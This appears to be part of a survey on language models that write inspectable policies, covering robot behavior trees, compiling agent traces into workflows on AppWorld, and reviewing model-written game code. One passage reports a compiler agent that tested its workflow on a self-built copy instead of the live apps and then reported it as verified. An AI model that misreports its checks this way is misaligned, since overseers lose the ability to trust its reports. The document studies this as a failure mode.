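The best rock-paper-scissors program is also hard to follow, because it runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each by the fifth power of its recent score. A predictor with twice the score of another therefore counts 32 times as much. Hennes and colleagues explain the design clearly from the commented code, and a reader can understand the general strategy. The program is decomposable in Lipton's terms but hardly simulatable, because a reader would have to update all 32 predictors after every round to predict one move by hand.

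### Behavior trees from written instructions

In robotics, language models also write behavior trees from instructions such as "patrol the hall and return to the dock". The model usually turns the instruction into a tree in one step, without evolutionary search. *CommandSwarm* (2026) does this for groups of robots. It accepts instructions in several languages and filters out unsafe commands before they become trees. The paper also lists earlier systems, several of which use models fine-tuned for this purpose that have about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards.

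A tree is a convenient output because software can reject it if it breaks the syntax or contains an action that the robot doesn't have. This check catches only some faults. If a model swaps the patrol robot's first and last branches, the tree passes the check, but it now starts with *Patrol*, which always returns Running, so the robot never charges or turns.

*BTGenBot-2* (2026) argues that tests must cover both a tree's structure and its execution, and introduces a benchmark of 32 navigation tasks and 20 object-handling tasks. It also measures how closely the text of the model's trees matches that of reference trees. One such score, ROUGE, rose from 46 to 82 as the training set grew from 600 to 5,204 examples. This shows that the model learned the format and the usual phrases, but not that its trees are valid or safe, since a patrol tree with its branches swapped contains the same words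 as the correct one.

In Potteiger and colleagues' work on robots, a language model fills in a behavior tree that gives rewards while a robot trains. The robot's controller is a separate learned policy. An auditor can read the tree to see what the training encouraged, but the robot may have learned something else.

### Turning an agent's work into a program

In all these experiments, the language model writes the policy but takes no part in running it. In everyday office and phone tasks, the model usually chooses every step, even when the same request comes up every week. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, tried to replace such an agent with a fixed workflow, which is a form of distillation.

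They used AppWorld, a simulated set of nine phone and web apps, and three kinds of request. A typical one was to move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and switch off the other alarms. An agent first handled 46 requests. A second agent, the compiler, read the records and wrote a workflow with up to three types of step:

- **Execute:** ordinary code, such as reading the list of alarms.
- **Decide:** a model picks from a fixed list of answers, such as "earlier" or "later". The software rejects any other answer.
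- **Generate:** a model writes free text or extracts a value. This text can't determine which step comes next.

| Request | Steps in workflow | Steps that call a model | Runs needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow popular artists in a genre | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| Move one alarm, switch off the rest | 16 | 2 | 41 |
| Remove songs by release year | 13 | 0 | 31 |

Only three of the 49 steps call a model, each time to choose from a list, but two of the three workflows call it in every run, so 20 of the 30 test runs needed a model. The workflows solved all 30 test cases, and the agent solved 29. The median workflow run cost 98 times less than the median agent run and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46.

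A workflow recovers its initial cost after C / (a − r) runs, where C is the cost of the recorded runs and the compilation, a is the cost of one agent run, and r is the cost of one workflow run. For the songs, this is $0.126 / $0.0041, or about 31 runs.

The test was fairly easy because every request used a wording that had already appeared in the records, and only the users, dates and databases were new. When the compiler had only one record, its alarm workflow solved four of ten cases and its song workflow two, because it treated details of that one request as fixed. Three records were enough to solve all ten. FlashScript, a similar system that García-Carrasco and colleagues describe, also generalized much worse when it worked from a single run than when it had a template of the request.

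*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) reports a less complete success on AppWorld. Its workflow for requesting money cut app calls from 34 to 11 and passed 15 of 21 checks on cases not used to compile it. The failed case needed a branch that never occurred in the records, and the workflow asked for help instead of guessing. The compiler refused to compile a second task because the records didn't show how to carry out an irreversible step, and a refusal like this is more useful to an overseer than a workflow that usually guesses right.

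### Why open-ended work resists compilation

The alarm request compiles well because a program can list everything that matters. The phone has a few alarms, each with a time and a label, and the app offers a small set of operations. A reviewer can go through the possible answers to each question and see what follows from each.

An agent that answers customer complaints has no such list. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take up to 10⁸⁰ forms. A decision tree would need to reduce the message to a few facts with tests such as "Is the customer asking for a refund?", and answering those takes a language model. The reply is open-ended too, so it needs what García-Carrasco and colleagues call a generate step, and software can check only whether that step's output has the right format. The workflow shows where the opaque part is and limits what it can affect, but doesn't explain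 what it will write.

The same limit applies to games. Lou and colleagues left out nine text games in which players act through free conversation, such as *Mafia*. They also limited their complete code policies to one-player games, because a good two-player policy often has to search through an opponent's possible replies.

When only part of the work is routine, a developer can compile that part and call the agent for the rest. PreAct, which García-Carrasco and colleagues also describe, replays a recorded on-screen procedure 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent and returns control to the agent when the screen looks unfamiliar. This saves money but improves oversight less than the share of compiled runs suggests. People can review the code for routine cases, but the unusual ones, where mistakes are more likely, still go to an agent that nobody can read.

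### Finding faults in code that a model wrote

One advantage of a code policy over a network's weights is that a reviewer can clearly compare versions. In *Code to Control*, a Pong program that aimed the paddle at the ball's current height lost with a score of −8. The language model then changed the target to the ball's predicted height five time steps later and made the paddle aim more precisely, and the new version scored 18. A reviewer can read this change in a minute and see why it helps, whereas two versions of a network differ in thousands of weights.

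Software can also test code with little effort before it runs. Lou and colleagues had a model write programs that check whether a move is legal, so that a language model's illegal moves never reach the game. Tests of up to 10,000 moves per game found no errors in 145 games. This is strong evidence but not proof, because if the moves were independent, a program with an error rate of 3 in 10,000 would still pass a 10,000-move test about 5% of the time.

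Tests are less reliable when the model that wrote the code also sets them up. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the compiler was supposed to check its workflow against the live apps. Instead, it ran the workflow on a copy it had built of the artists it had seen in the records, and reported that the workflow was verified. Another workflow made every change correctly but did not send the system a notice that the task was complete. The researchers fixed both problems by making the written instructions more explicit.

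Compiling the same records again also produced different workflows. The three versions for the artist request had 20, 15 and 19 steps. All passed the ten tests, but a reviewer who has approved one version would have to review the next one from scratch.

A language model's revisions can also make its code worse. In the Atari experiments, the model received the program, its score and a record of the game before each revision. Over 360 episodes, 28% of the scores were more than a quarter lower than the previous one. No program crashed or chose an invalid action, so a check for valid code would have passed all these bad revisions. The search recovered because it kept the best version, but identifying the best version requires a score that captures what people want.

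There is much less evidence on human reviewers. Hu, Tong and colleagues showed their programs to 20 graduate students with a computer science background, who reported that they understood the code and found the comments particularly helpful. Because the students did not have to predict what a program would do or find a fault in it, their answers are weaker evidence than the prediction test with the simulated car.

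Although comments have been praised, they also warrant caution because they have no effect on what the program does. Suppose a lander program labels its last group of rules "low altitude" in a comment, but the word `else` is missing before them. The rules would then also apply high above the ground whenever no earlier rule had applied, and the craft would brake much too early and waste fuel. A reader who trusted the comment would miss the error. Reviewers could guard against this by first reading the code without its comments and writing down what each part does, then comparing their notes with the model's explanation.
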